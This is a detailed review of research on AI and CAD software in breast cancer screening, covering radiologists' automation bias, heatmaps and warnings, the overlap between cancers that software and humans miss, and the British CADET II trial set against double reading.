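The miss rate and the loss must refer to the same cancers. The Google software that Kelly and colleagues tested missed 9% of cancers found at the original screen, but 46% when cancers diagnosed later were included. Combining the 46% with a loss of 32 points would be wrong, because human readers had not acted on most of the later cancers either, so following the software could not have made them miss many more of these.

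Even when the software helps more women than it harms, some women are worse off. At a miss rate of 10%, readers using the software fail to recall 32 of every 1,000 women with cancer whom they would have recalled without it. A second reader who works without the software might catch some of these cancers. If both readers use the same software, neither gets the right prompt on these images, so the second reading provides less protection.

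A second reader may also correct software less effectively than she corrects a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readings that followed either a radiologist's first reading or the software's. The second reader's decision was final. As first readers, the radiologists and the software had almost the same sensitivity, 84.3% and 83.6%. Final sensitivity was 85.2% after the software, compared with 90.7% after a radiologist, and final specificity was 79.5%, compared with 83.6%. These results are consistent with second readers relying on the software's assessment, but the difference in sensitivity may be partly due to chance. The confidence interval for the software's sensitivity as first reader runs from 76% to 91%.

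### Heatmaps and a first opinion

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposes safeguards that include displaying the system's confidence and teaching users how it reaches its results. Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software, are a common attempt to explain those results, but the evidence on them is conflicting.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan found a large benefit. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without help, then with software, then with software and heatmaps, at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the software's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding in half of these altered cases, and only after forming a first opinion in the other half.

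| Altered cases in which the wrong suggestion prevailed | Software alone | Software with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown before the radiologist decided | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Suggestion shown after a first opinion | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to work with or without heatmaps and found no significant difference in errors. Their design is stronger on this point because Pesapane's radiologists always used the heatmaps last, when they were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. However, a senior radiologist, rather than software, drew the heatmaps in the randomised experiment.

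How the Milan team altered the suggestions may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original assessment, they would sometimes have contradicted the altered category and revealed the error. In a real software error, the heatmap and the category come from the same faulty assessment. When the suggestion came first, heatmaps lowered the odds of following a wrong one by 44% after statistical adjustment, compared with 62% in the raw counts.

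The table also gives some reason to doubt the advice to read the images before looking at the software's output. With the software alone, radiologists abandoned a correct first opinion for a wrong suggestion almost as often as they followed a wrong suggestion shown from the start. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nevertheless recommends forming an opinion first and calls this the cheapest available protection.

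Software could also indicate when its own assessment is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% for a system of this kind presented in December 2026. To show that the system reduces automation bias, researchers would have to compare how often readers follow wrong results with and without the reliability information.

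### Telling users that the software is fallible

A mild warning costs less than a new display but seems to have little effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues divided their radiologists into four groups. One group watched a video about the limitations of medical AI, one watched a video about its strengths, one watched a video about both, and one watched no video. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

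In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested a stronger warning on lay people. Each of their first two experiments had 40 participants from the University of Warwick's volunteer pool, all untrained in reading mammograms. The researchers pasted masses onto normal mammograms, taught participants to recognise them, and gave them ten seconds per image. Red boxes marked the correct location for 60% of the masses and the wrong location for 20%, while the remaining 20% had no box. The researchers chose which masses to mark, so the unmarked ones were not necessarily harder to see.

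In the first experiment, half the participants read that the prompts greatly help people find cancers. The others read that the prompts were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. Both groups made about the same number of errors.

The second experiment used blunter instructions. One group read that the prompts were accurate and should be used, and the other that they were often incorrect and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the red box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a normal image. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers, probably because a red box attracts attention even when people try to ignore it.

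The evidence for the reductions in misses and false alarms is weak, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.03. Since the comparison group had been encouraged to use the prompts, some of the difference may come from that encouragement rather than the warning. It would also be hard to give radiologists the same warning, because good software is usually right and a programme that buys it wants readers to use it.

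Doctors trained in AI can still follow its bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, received a language model's suggestions on written cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the training reduced the harm.

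The strong warning in Kunar and Watson's experiment made no detectable difference for cancers without any prompt. Participants who ignore a misplaced box can still search the rest of the image, but an image without a box has no prompt for them to ignore. A third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancers in 10% of the images instead of half. The warning then reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Even 10% is about ten times the share in screening.

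## Whether deep-learning software and radiologists miss the same cancers

In studies on stored images, unlike in the reader experiments, the software cannot influence the radiologists, because they read the mammograms without it. Researchers later run the software on the same images and use the women's subsequent diagnoses to sort the cancers into four groups: found by both, by the radiologists only, by the software only, or by neither.

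Researchers often choose a cut-off score at which the software flags as many healthy women as a human reader does, or finds as many cancers. Changing the cut-off changes which cancers count as missed by the software.

McKinney and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2020, using Google software. According to Kelly and colleagues, who later tested a newer version, the software in the 2020 study performed at least as well as British and American radiologists. *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) tested three products on images from a programme with double reading, both as independent readers and in combination with radiologists.

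Critical reviews followed, including one by Freeman and colleagues in 2021. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) cites several reviews that found most of the favourable studies at high risk of bias or hard to apply to real screening. Many of the studies had not used a representative sample of women. Elhakim and colleagues therefore analysed four years of screening in an entire Danish region.

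### Counting the joint misses

The clearest published counts come from *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a Korean study of 454 women who developed a new cancer in the other breast after having breast cancer.

| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| Software missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
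| All | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The radiologists missed 211 of the 454 cancers, and the software missed 183. Both missed the same 145 cancers, which is 1.7 times the roughly 85 expected if their misses were unrelated (211 × 183 / 454). The software missed 16% of the cancers that the radiologists found and 69% of those that the radiologists missed.

These women are not typical of a screening population. The study's big advantage is that doctors found many cancers that the mammogram alone would have missed, because Korean hospitals often add ultrasound for such patients. In ordinary screening, some of these cancers would have stayed unknown for years. A disadvantage is that some radiologists may have had access to the ultrasound when they judged the mammogram.

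Some of the 145 cancers probably left no visible sign on the mammogram. If the software misses 16% of visible cancers, whether or not a radiologist has found them, then the radiologists missed about 78 visible cancers, of which the software found 66 and missed 12. The other 133 of the 145 would have been invisible. That is 63% of the radiologists' misses, close to the 61% of Swedish interval cancers that left no visible sign in the review by Lång and colleagues. The comparison is rough, but invisible cancers could explain nearly all of the excess in the Korean data.

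The Danish study covers 257,671 examinations and 2,041 cancers diagnosed at screening or within two years. The researchers set one of the two cut-offs so that the software's sensitivity matched the first reader's.

| | Cancers | Flagged by first reader | Flagged by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the screen | 1,479 | 1,262 | 1,162 |
| Interval cancers | 562 | 39 | 139 |
| All | 2,041 | 1,301 | 1,301 |

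The first reader and the software flagged the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. Even if they never flagged the same interval cancer, they flagged at most 178 of them in total, so both missed at least 384. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 268 of all 2,041 cancers. Here too, an unknown number of the interval cancers were invisible or did not yet exist at screening. The software flagged 4.0% of examinations to reach the same sensitivity as the first reader, who flagged 2.7%.

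### Which cancers each side misses

British test sets give better evidence on visible cancers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared Lunit's software with 1,258 screening readers on 328 cancers from the national programme's quality-assurance sets. The average reader missed 17% of the cancers. The software failed to mark the right spot for 13 of them, and the median miss rate among readers for those 13 was 63%. A typical reader would therefore miss about eight of the 13, compared with about two if the software's misses were unrelated to how hard the cancers were for people to find.

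In three-quarters of the 13 cases, at least 27% of readers found the cancer, so invisible cancers cannot explain this result. A single kind of lesion does not explain it either, because the 13 included masses, calcifications, asymmetries and a distortion of the tissue.

Software and radiologists tend to find the same cancers difficult, but there are exceptions. In one case, only 9% of readers missed a 17 mm distortion. The software marked it but gave it a score of 7, below the recall threshold of 10. It gave a score of 15 to another spot in the same breast that hardly any reader had marked. This counts as a success for the software when results are counted by breast, but in practice the woman might have had a biopsy in the wrong place.

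The cancers that software misses seem to be smaller than those that human readers miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for those the software missed and 21 mm for those people missed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found a similar difference. Its software missed 8 of 95 cancers, with an average size of 10 mm, while the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16 mm. Lobular cancers, which often grow without forming a distinct lump, made up 6 of the 15 that human readers missed but only 15 of all 95. The numbers are small, and because several people read each case, they had more chances than the software to miss a cancer.

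Larger studies partly support this pattern. Kelly and colleagues found that the software's advantage over readers was greatest for lesions of 20 to 30 mm. In the Danish data, the software flagged slightly fewer invasive cancers of up to 10 mm than the first reader and slightly more of 21 to 50 mm, but chance could explain both differences.

A more worrying Danish result is that the software flagged 75 of the 207 cancers without oestrogen receptors, while the first reader flagged 96. Hormone treatment does not help against these cancers. Elhakim and colleagues compared dozens of subgroups and saw no consistent pattern, so this result needs confirmation in another population before anyone treats it as a known weakness.

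### Interval cancers that software would have flagged

Software flags some cancers on mammograms that both human readers passed as normal. The number depends largely on how many women it flags in total. The Norwegian figures below come from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, which covers more than a million examinations. The Swedish figure is for the 429 women studied by Lång and colleagues, as summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The British figures are from Kelly and colleagues.

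| | Women flagged | Interval cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1% | 8% |
| Denmark | 2.7% | 19% |
| Denmark | 4.0% | 25% |
| Britain | 6.5% | 25% |
| Norway | 10% | 38% |
| Sweden | about 10% | 33% |

Flagging 10% of women at random would catch about 10% of interval cancers, and the software clearly does better than that. But a flag is only useful if it leads a radiologist to the cancer. In the Swedish study, the software gave its top score to 143 of the 429 examinations. In 83 of these, it had marked the right spot and radiologists could see at least subtle signs there in hindsight. Those 83 made up 19% of all the interval cancers. The share fell to 11% with a cut-off that flags 4% of women, and to below 5% with one that flags 1%.

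British results show a similar drop when only correctly located cancers are counted. At the two London centres studied by Warren and colleagues, the software flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the exact lesion in 16%. For cancers found at the next routine screen, the figures were 29% and 15%.

The results in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* look more favourable. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. The software correctly marked 16 of 46 interval cancers (35%) and marked only the wrong place in 11. However, the researchers counted marks on every examination that scored 8 or more out of 10, and a programme could not normally recall nearly so many women. Radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 19 of the 46, even in hindsight. In a Swiss programme, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025),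 in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found visible signs in only 37 of 119 interval cancers.

Running a second product would catch more cancers only if it flagged some that the first missed. On nearly the same set of Norwegian examinations, one product placed 93% of screen-detected cancers and 38% of interval cancers in its highest-scoring tenth, and another placed 92% and 45%. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* compared four algorithms on 112,621 British mammograms that readers had passed as normal. The best algorithm placed about 27% of later interval cancers in the top 4% of scores. These totals do not show whether the products flagged the same cancers. Two products that each catch 40% could together catch from 40% to 80%, and only a cross-tabulation like the Korean one, with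 a second product in place of the radiologists, would narrow that range.

### Rule-out reading and the correlation on the EMBED images

In rule-out reading, the software discards the least suspicious examinations and a radiologist reads only the rest, so a recall requires a positive result from both. If the software discards a cancer that the radiologist would have missed anyway, the woman loses nothing. Shared misses are a drawback when the software is used as a second reader, because it adds little if it misses the same cancers as the first.

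Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) modelled this with FDA support in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. They used copulas, which are formulas that combine two separate score distributions into a joint one with a given correlation, and set separate correlations for cancers and normal cases. They proved that stronger correlation on cancers makes rule-out reading more accurate, while stronger correlation on normal cases makes it less accurate. Both effects reverse when the software can add recalls instead.

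The model's test set had 119 images with cancer and 271 without, from EMBED, a public collection of mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta. The correlation between the radiologists' assessments and the software's scores was 0.40 for cancers and 0.09 for normal images. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76.3%. The table shows the sensitivity of rule-out reading at three cut-offs. The second row is the product of the two separate sensitivities, which is the sensitivity expected if the correlation were zero.

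| | Strict cut-off | Middle cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's own sensitivity | 72.3% | 85% | 98% |
| Rule-out sensitivity if unrelated | 55.2% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| Rule-out sensitivity observed | 62.2% | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Error from assuming zero correlation, in points | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

At the strict cut-off, the software and the radiologists missed the same 13.6% of cancer images. If their misses had been unrelated, the overlap would have been only 6.6%. The actual overlap was about twice that, which is close to what the British trial found for early CAD. The seven-point difference is the covariance from the probability model. Assuming zero correlation therefore makes rule-out reading look seven points worse than it was, and would make the software look too good as a second reader.

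With a correlation of 0.40, the simplest version of the model predicts a sensitivity of about 60%, much closer to the observed 62.2%. The measured correlation is probably too low because the radiologists recorded only a few broad categories. At the lenient cut-off, sensitivity rises from 76.3% to 76.5%, but discarding cases cannot raise a radiologist's sensitivity, so differences of a fraction of a point in this table mean little.

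The software's false alarms were almost unrelated to the radiologists'. Radiologists alone wrongly flagged 23.2% of the normal images, and the strict cut-off reduced this to 6.6%, close to the 7.0% expected if the two made false alarms independently.

For cancers, Mastrianni and colleagues found a correlation between software and radiologists of 0.67 in Swedish screening data, and of 0.45 for a typical radiologist in a Dutch reader experiment. The software differed in each case, so there is no single correlation for radiologists and AI. The EMBED software had entered a public competition and was less accurate than the radiologists. The team also counted images instead of women, and counted a cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 180 days of the screen. Many interval cancers are diagnosed later than that, and these are the cancers that the radiologists and the software are most likely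 to have both missed.

Norwegian data suggest that rule-out reading would lose few of the cancers that radiologists now find. In the study of a million mammograms, the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations contained 1.8% of screen-detected cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a tomosynthesis study in which discarding about 70% of the readings would have missed 2.7%. Both estimates assume that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before. Mastrianni and colleagues expect radiologists to change their thresholds, because cancer would be more common among the remaining cases.

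### Cancers that neither side found

These studies count a cancer only if someone diagnoses it. In a retrospective study, women whom radiologists recalled have had further tests, but those whom only the software flags have not. A real cancer that only the software flags can therefore count as a false alarm until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screen. Elhakim and colleagues warn that this favours the radiologists. If neither the radiologists nor the software flag a cancer, the study counts the woman as healthy unless the cancer is diagnosed later.

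Warren and colleagues' data show how much the length of follow-up affects the count of cancers that neither the first reader nor the software flagged. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the screen | 352 | 3 (1%) |
| With interval cancers added | 488 | 95 (19%) |
| With cancers from the next screen added | 723 | 250 (35%) |

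The first row is far too optimistic because the study includes these cancers only if the programme's own readers found them. The last row is too pessimistic because it includes cancers that were not yet visible on the first mammogram. Long follow-up also inflates the software's measured accuracy when the software marks a harmless spot and a cancer later develops elsewhere.

Extra imaging soon after the mammogram gives a better count of missed cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Extra magnetic resonance imaging revealed nine of the 18 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. The software had marked the right place in three of the 18. Most screening programmes do not offer such imaging to everyone, and the women who receive it differ from the rest, so it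 cannot give a corrected figure for ordinary screening.

### When arbitrators see the software's flags

Researchers can also use stored images to simulate a programme in which software replaces one reader. Such simulations generally favour the software. When Kelly and colleagues combined the first reader's decisions with the software's, the combination flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had not, and missed 40 that the human readers had flagged. Most cancers in both groups were higher-risk.

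Arbitration is hard to assess because, when only the software flags a woman, there is often no record of what an arbitrator would have decided. Elhakim and colleagues therefore simulated an arbitrator who was as accurate as the real ones had been on average. With the software replacing the first reader, the simulated programme recalled 130 women with interval cancers, compared with 30 in reality. The software alone had flagged 139 such women, so the programme kept almost all of the software's advantage.

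But the real arbitrators' average was based on cancers that at least one radiologist had noticed. A cancer that only the software has flagged may be much harder to confirm. Elhakim and colleagues also criticise two other solutions. One team left out the cases without a recorded arbitration, and another used the second reader's old decision, which removes the software's influence from the result.

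Warren and colleagues avoided the problem by having people arbitrate the cases again with the software's marks visible. The table shows how many women with cancer each pair flagged and how many the arbitrators then recalled. These numbers were also calculated from the published percentages.

| | Two readers | First reader and software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers flagged | 21 | 44 |
| Interval cancers recalled | 8 | 12 |
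| Cancers of the next screen flagged | 30 | 80 |
| Cancers of the next screen recalled | 13 | 19 |
| All cancers flagged | 403 | 473 |
| All cancers recalled | 347 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the software flagged 70 more cancers than the human pair. It also flagged more healthy women (11.8% compared with 8.7%), but flagging that many extra women at random would have caught only about ten of the cancers that the two human readers had missed. The human readers may not have been fully independent, since second readers at these centres could see the first reader's decision.

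After arbitration, the lead was nine cancers, which could be due to chance. The arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the software had flagged, 80 of them interval cancers or cancers found at the next screen. Experts had recorded the true location for 84 of the 93. In 36 of these, the software marked only the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to distrust it. In 24 it marked only the cancer, in 20 it marked the cancer and other spots, and in four it found one of several cancers.

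Earlier mammograms, which the software did not use, may explain some of the dismissals. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in this arm. An arbitrator who sees that a marked spot has not changed in three years has a reason to call it harmless, but will sometimes be wrong. About 93% of the women the arbitrators reviewed also had no cancer, and the arbitrators correctly dismissed roughly three-quarters of the software's false alarms. Most of them said afterwards that they "somewhat trusted" the software, and more than half thought it was unreliable on calcifications.

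## Trials of one reader with early software against two readers

Two British studies in the 2000s tested early CAD in working screening services where, unlike in studies of stored images, readers' decisions affected patients. Both compared one reader using the software with the usual two readers. In the smaller study, a second reader found several more cancers, but the software added hardly any. In the larger one, CADET II, the two methods found almost exactly the same number of cancers, yet the NHS continued to use two readers.

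### The London study

Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson published the smaller study in *Radiology* in 2005. It covered 6,111 women screened in south-west London in 2003 and early 2004. *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* (Ridley, 2005) describes the procedure. Two people read each woman's films independently. Each recorded an opinion, looked at the software's prompts on a screen beside the films, and then recorded a revised opinion. If either reader considered recalling a woman, her case went to arbitration.

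Because the readers recorded both opinions, the researchers could compare three ways of reading the same films:

| | Share of cancers found |
|---|---|
| One reader | 90.2% |
| One reader with CAD | 91.5% |
| Two readers | 98.4% |

The software raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points, and a second reader raised it by 8.2. Only 61 women had cancer, so these gains amount to less than one more woman detected with the software and five more with a second reader. The sensitivities for one reader alone, with the software and with a second reader are all too high, because the researchers counted only cancers that at least one of the two readers found with the software's help.

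The software correctly marked 51 of the 61 cancers, but readers ignored or overruled 78% of its correct prompts for cancers they had first missed. That percentage comes from very few decisions, since the readers missed a cancer in only about 12 of their 122 readings of these cancers, if the single-reader figure is an average over both readers. Khoo and colleagues suspected that false prompts were the cause, because readers had to dismiss about 180 for every correct one.

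If readers searched less carefully because they knew prompts were coming, this would have exaggerated the software's benefit, so it cannot explain why the benefit was so small. The software also increased recalls by 5.8%, to 6.1% of women, and reading time from 25 to 45 seconds per case. One reader with the software therefore needed almost as much total reading time as two without it.

### The design of CADET II

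Before CADET II, Fiona Gilbert's team had single readers use CAD to re-read more than 10,000 mammograms from 1996. These readers found as many cancers as the original pairs had. According to *The CADET trial* (Arney, 2008), the team worried that readers might recall women more freely when no one would actually be called back. They therefore ran CADET II on women attending routine screening in Nottingham, Manchester and Coventry.

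Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, recruited 31,057 women. They randomly assigned whole batches of films, as Gilbert (2008), in *CADET 2 results/computer-aided detection update*, explains. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) gives the size of each group:

| Reading scheme | Women | Ratio |
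|---|---|---|
| Two readers only | 1,152 | 1 |
| One reader with CAD only | 1,182 | 1 |
| Both schemes | 28,723 | 28 |

According to Brentnall and colleagues, the two small groups were included so that readers could not always count on someone else reading the same films. This was a weak safeguard, because a reader using CAD was the only reader for just 4% of the women whose films she read. The two groups together contained only 20 cancers, too few for a useful comparison.

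The main comparison therefore uses the 28,204 women in the large group with usable results. Two readers assessed each woman's films in the usual way and another reader assessed them with CAD, giving a matched pair of results. If either scheme led to a recall, she had further tests. Matching makes the comparison much more precise because cancers that both schemes find do not affect the difference between them. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 40 cancers between two separate groups of this size, but only about 15 with matched pairs.

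The 27 readers were 17 radiologists, 8 radiographers and 2 breast clinicians. Those who used CAD trained for four days, including two days of practice on old films.

### Equal totals, different cancers

| | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Sensitivity | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Women recalled | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

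The difference in recall was statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) gives a wide confidence interval for sensitivity, from 7.4 points worse with CAD to 6.6 points better. At the unfavourable end, one reader with CAD would find about 17 fewer cancers than two readers, or 0.6 fewer per 1,000 women screened. A second reader normally adds 0.7 to 0.8 per 1,000, so the trial's results are consistent with losing most of this benefit.

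The totals are almost equal, but the schemes did not find the same cancers:

| | Found by reader with CAD | Missed by reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Found by two readers | 170 | 29 |
| Missed by two readers | 28 | Unknown |

One cancer in four was found by only one of the schemes. One reader with CAD found 28 cancers that two readers missed, but missed 29 that they found. Gilbert and colleagues found no significant difference in pathology between these two sets of tumours, so neither scheme seems to have been better at finding the more dangerous ones.

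The unknown number in the table, the count of cancers both schemes missed, matters most for judging independence. All the percentages above are shares of the 227 cancers that at least one scheme found. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' warning that these percentages overestimate sensitivity, because data on interval cancers were still incomplete. The researchers added that the difference between the schemes would not change, because both had missed the same interval cancers. That is nearly true, but the difference doesn't show how often both schemes missed a cancer.

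If the two schemes' misses had been unrelated, they would have jointly missed about five cancers (28 × 29 / 170). Later British data suggest about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 80 in this trial. If 39% of these had left at least subtle signs on the films, as in the Swedish review of interval cancers, the schemes jointly missed about 30 visible cancers. The published results would be the same with either number, but the two readers would have found 85% of the cancers that the reader with CAD missed if there were five joint misses, and only about half if there were 30.

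### What the reader with CAD missed

James, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) re-examined the films to see what kinds of cancer each scheme had found (*Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*). Yee (2010) gives the counts for the 219 cancers whose type was known (*Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*). A parenchymal deformity is a distortion in the pattern of the breast tissue, and an asymmetric density is a dense area with no counterpart in the other breast.

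| | Found by both | Two readers only | Reader with CAD only | Correctly marked by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 116 | 13 | 16 | 87% |
| Calcifications | 41 | 6 | 7 | 100% |
| Parenchymal deformities | 6 | 7 | 1 | 50% |
| Asymmetric densities | 2 | 1 | 3 | 80% |

The software marked every calcification, but the reader using CAD still missed six that the two readers found. In each case, she either rejected the correct prompt or failed to look at it properly, as readers in the London study often did.

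The software's misses may have mattered most for deformities. The two readers found 13 of the 14, and the reader with CAD found 7. Yee explains that the algorithms looked for a central density, which deformities lack. The published counts do not link marks to recalls, so they cannot show whether the software marked the 7 that the reader found and missed the other 7. Deformities are also hard for people to see, and two readers have two chances to notice one, so a single reader without software might have missed just as many.

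James and colleagues also found that the cancers only the two readers detected tended to be in denser breasts. In Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, James notes that deformities and asymmetric densities are common among interval cancers. The cancers on which the schemes differed most may therefore resemble those that both missed.

Conference reports only partly show what readers did when the software missed a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, the software had correctly marked 68% of the cancers that only the two readers recalled, so the reader with CAD missed most of these cancers despite a correct prompt. The software missed the rest, perhaps nine cancers. The same report says that readers with CAD also recalled some women whose cancers had no correct prompt.

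A later presentation covered 201 cancers for which the software's prompts were known. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that the reader with CAD recalled 160 and ignored 16 that the software had marked correctly. The 160 must include only correctly marked cancers, since she missed only 29 of the 227 cancers in total. The software would then have marked 176 of the 201 cancers and missed 25. The reader would have failed to recall 16 of the 176 marked cancers (9%) and at most 13 of the 25 unmarked ones.

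Even an exact figure for those 25 would not show whether the missing prompts misled her, because no reader assessed the same films alone without CAD. The count also leaves out any cancer that the software and all the readers missed.

### Where the extra recalls came from

Brentnall and colleagues later reanalysed the trial to look for differences between readers. When their figures are added up by centre, nearly all the extra recalls come from one centre.

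| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,537 | 9,355 | 9,312 |
| Recalled by two readers | 342 (3.6%) | 354 (3.8%) | 251 (2.7%) |
| Recalled by reader with CAD | 355 (3.7%) | 490 (5.2%) | 255 (2.7%) |
| Cancers found by two readers | 60 | 82 | 57 |
| Cancers found by reader with CAD | 56 | 82 | 60 |

Of the 153 extra recalls, 136 were at centre 2, where they did not increase the number of cancers found. At the other two centres, the schemes recalled almost the same number of women. Most of the nine CAD readers at centre 2 had high recall rates, so a single unusual reader cannot have caused the excess.

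Brentnall and colleagues suggest a difference in local policy or in the women screened. A difference in the women is less convincing, because both schemes assessed the same women. Arbitration is a likelier cause. At centre 2, several readers discussed each disagreement between the two human readers, which may have kept recalls low under double reading. Before the trial, Gilbert had argued in Diagnostic Imaging's *Screening remains ultimate hurdle* that a reader with CAD should also be able to refer cases to a colleague. She recommended arbitration for these readers again after the trial.

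Readers' experience may also matter. At centres 1 and 3, arbitration and the other readers overruled newer readers' recalls more often than those of experienced readers. With double reading, a service can pair a new reader with an experienced one, but a single reader with CAD works without that colleague. CADET II did not test new readers working alone with CAD, because everyone who used CAD had at least four years' experience. Those with more than six years were somewhat more likely to recall healthy women whom the two readers had not recalled. This pattern depended on three of the 18 readers, and Brentnall and colleagues call it weak.

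### Can the software stand in for a second reader?

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading. CADET II is good evidence for this if the only measure is the number of cancers found. The women were ordinary screening patients, the readings affected their care, and the two methods' totals differed by one cancer.

The researchers also concluded that CAD could improve detection in countries that use only one reader. This inference is much weaker because no group in the trial had one reader without software. First readers' decisions could have provided that comparison, but centre 2 seems to have decided who counted as the first reader after the results were known.

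Indirect evidence suggests that the software helped. In the London study, one reader alone found 92% as many cancers as two, and the figure from 33 English centres was 91%. At that rate, a single reader without software would have found about 182 cancers in CADET II, whereas the reader with CAD found 198. CADET II used a newer version of the software than the London study, and better software or training might explain its larger gain. But this comparison combines different services and readers, and a gap of 16 cancers is only just outside what chance would usually produce. American results from the previous year were also unfavourable to CAD.

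Equal totals are much weaker evidence of whether the reader was an independent check, because she could have reached 198 cancers in either of two ways. She might have searched every film as if the software did not exist and then found a few more cancers from its prompts. Or she might have relied on the software, finding more of the cancers it marked but fewer of those it missed, as the experiments by Alberdi and colleagues suggest.

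The trial does not show how much of the disagreement over the 57 cancers found by only one scheme came from the software and how much came from having different readers. Two ordinary pairs of readers would also disagree about some cancers if they read the same films, and the trial did not measure how many.

### Why the NHS kept two readers

In 2001, NHS Cancer Screening Programmes published *Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*, a working party's report meant to identify the research needed before the programme could introduce CAD. In 2005, Taylor and colleagues concluded that their reader experiment did not justify using CAD and that more research was necessary.

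CADET II seemed to supply that research when the programme needed more readers because it was preparing to invite younger and older women. In Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors workload* (2008), Gilbert said that CAD would let the same number of experts read more mammograms. But Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues report in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (2011) that the programme had not introduced single reading with CAD. Screening units were meeting the demand by training radiographers and other staff to read mammograms.

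Guerriero and colleagues, who included members of the CADET II team, also calculated that the change would cost more than it saved. For a large screening unit, the difference per 1,000 women was:

| | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Reading | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | +£475 |
| Maintenance | +£144 |
| Training | +£20 |
| Tests after extra recalls | +£764 |
| Total | +£227 |

Without the extra recalls, CAD would have saved £537 per 1,000 women. Nearly all of the extra recalls came from one centre, so if a local policy caused them, other centres might not have had this cost.

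The model assumed that a reader takes no longer with CAD than without it, but the reader in the London study took 80% longer. Applying that increase would cut the saving on reading from £1,176 to about £235, and CAD would then cost about £400 more than double reading even with no extra recalls. This correction is rough because the reading times came from an older version of the software.

Both British studies used scanned film, but by 2011 the programme was moving to digital mammography, for which no prospective study had compared the two schemes. Azavedo and colleagues, reviewing the question for Sweden's health technology agency, found only four studies that met their criteria. They rated CADET II as moderate quality and the other three, including the London study, as low. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that one reader with CAD was at least as accurate as two readers, partly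 because follow-up in CADET II was incomplete and its readers were very experienced.

A decade later, British policy still treated two human readers as the standard that software had to meet. In *Breast Cancer*, a written parliamentary answer from March 2021, Churchill (2021) said that no large prospective trial had yet shown AI to be at least as good as two independent human readers.

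## Trials of deep-learning software in programmes with two readers

Two large prospective trials of deep-learning software began in Sweden in April 2021. In MASAI, radiologists read mammograms with the software's score and marks in view. In ScreenTrustCAD, they read without the software's results and saw its flags only at the consensus meeting. In both trials, one radiologist with the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, but only ScreenTrustCAD kept the radiologist's initial reading independent of the software. EDITH, a British trial that began recruiting in November 2026, tests both arrangements.

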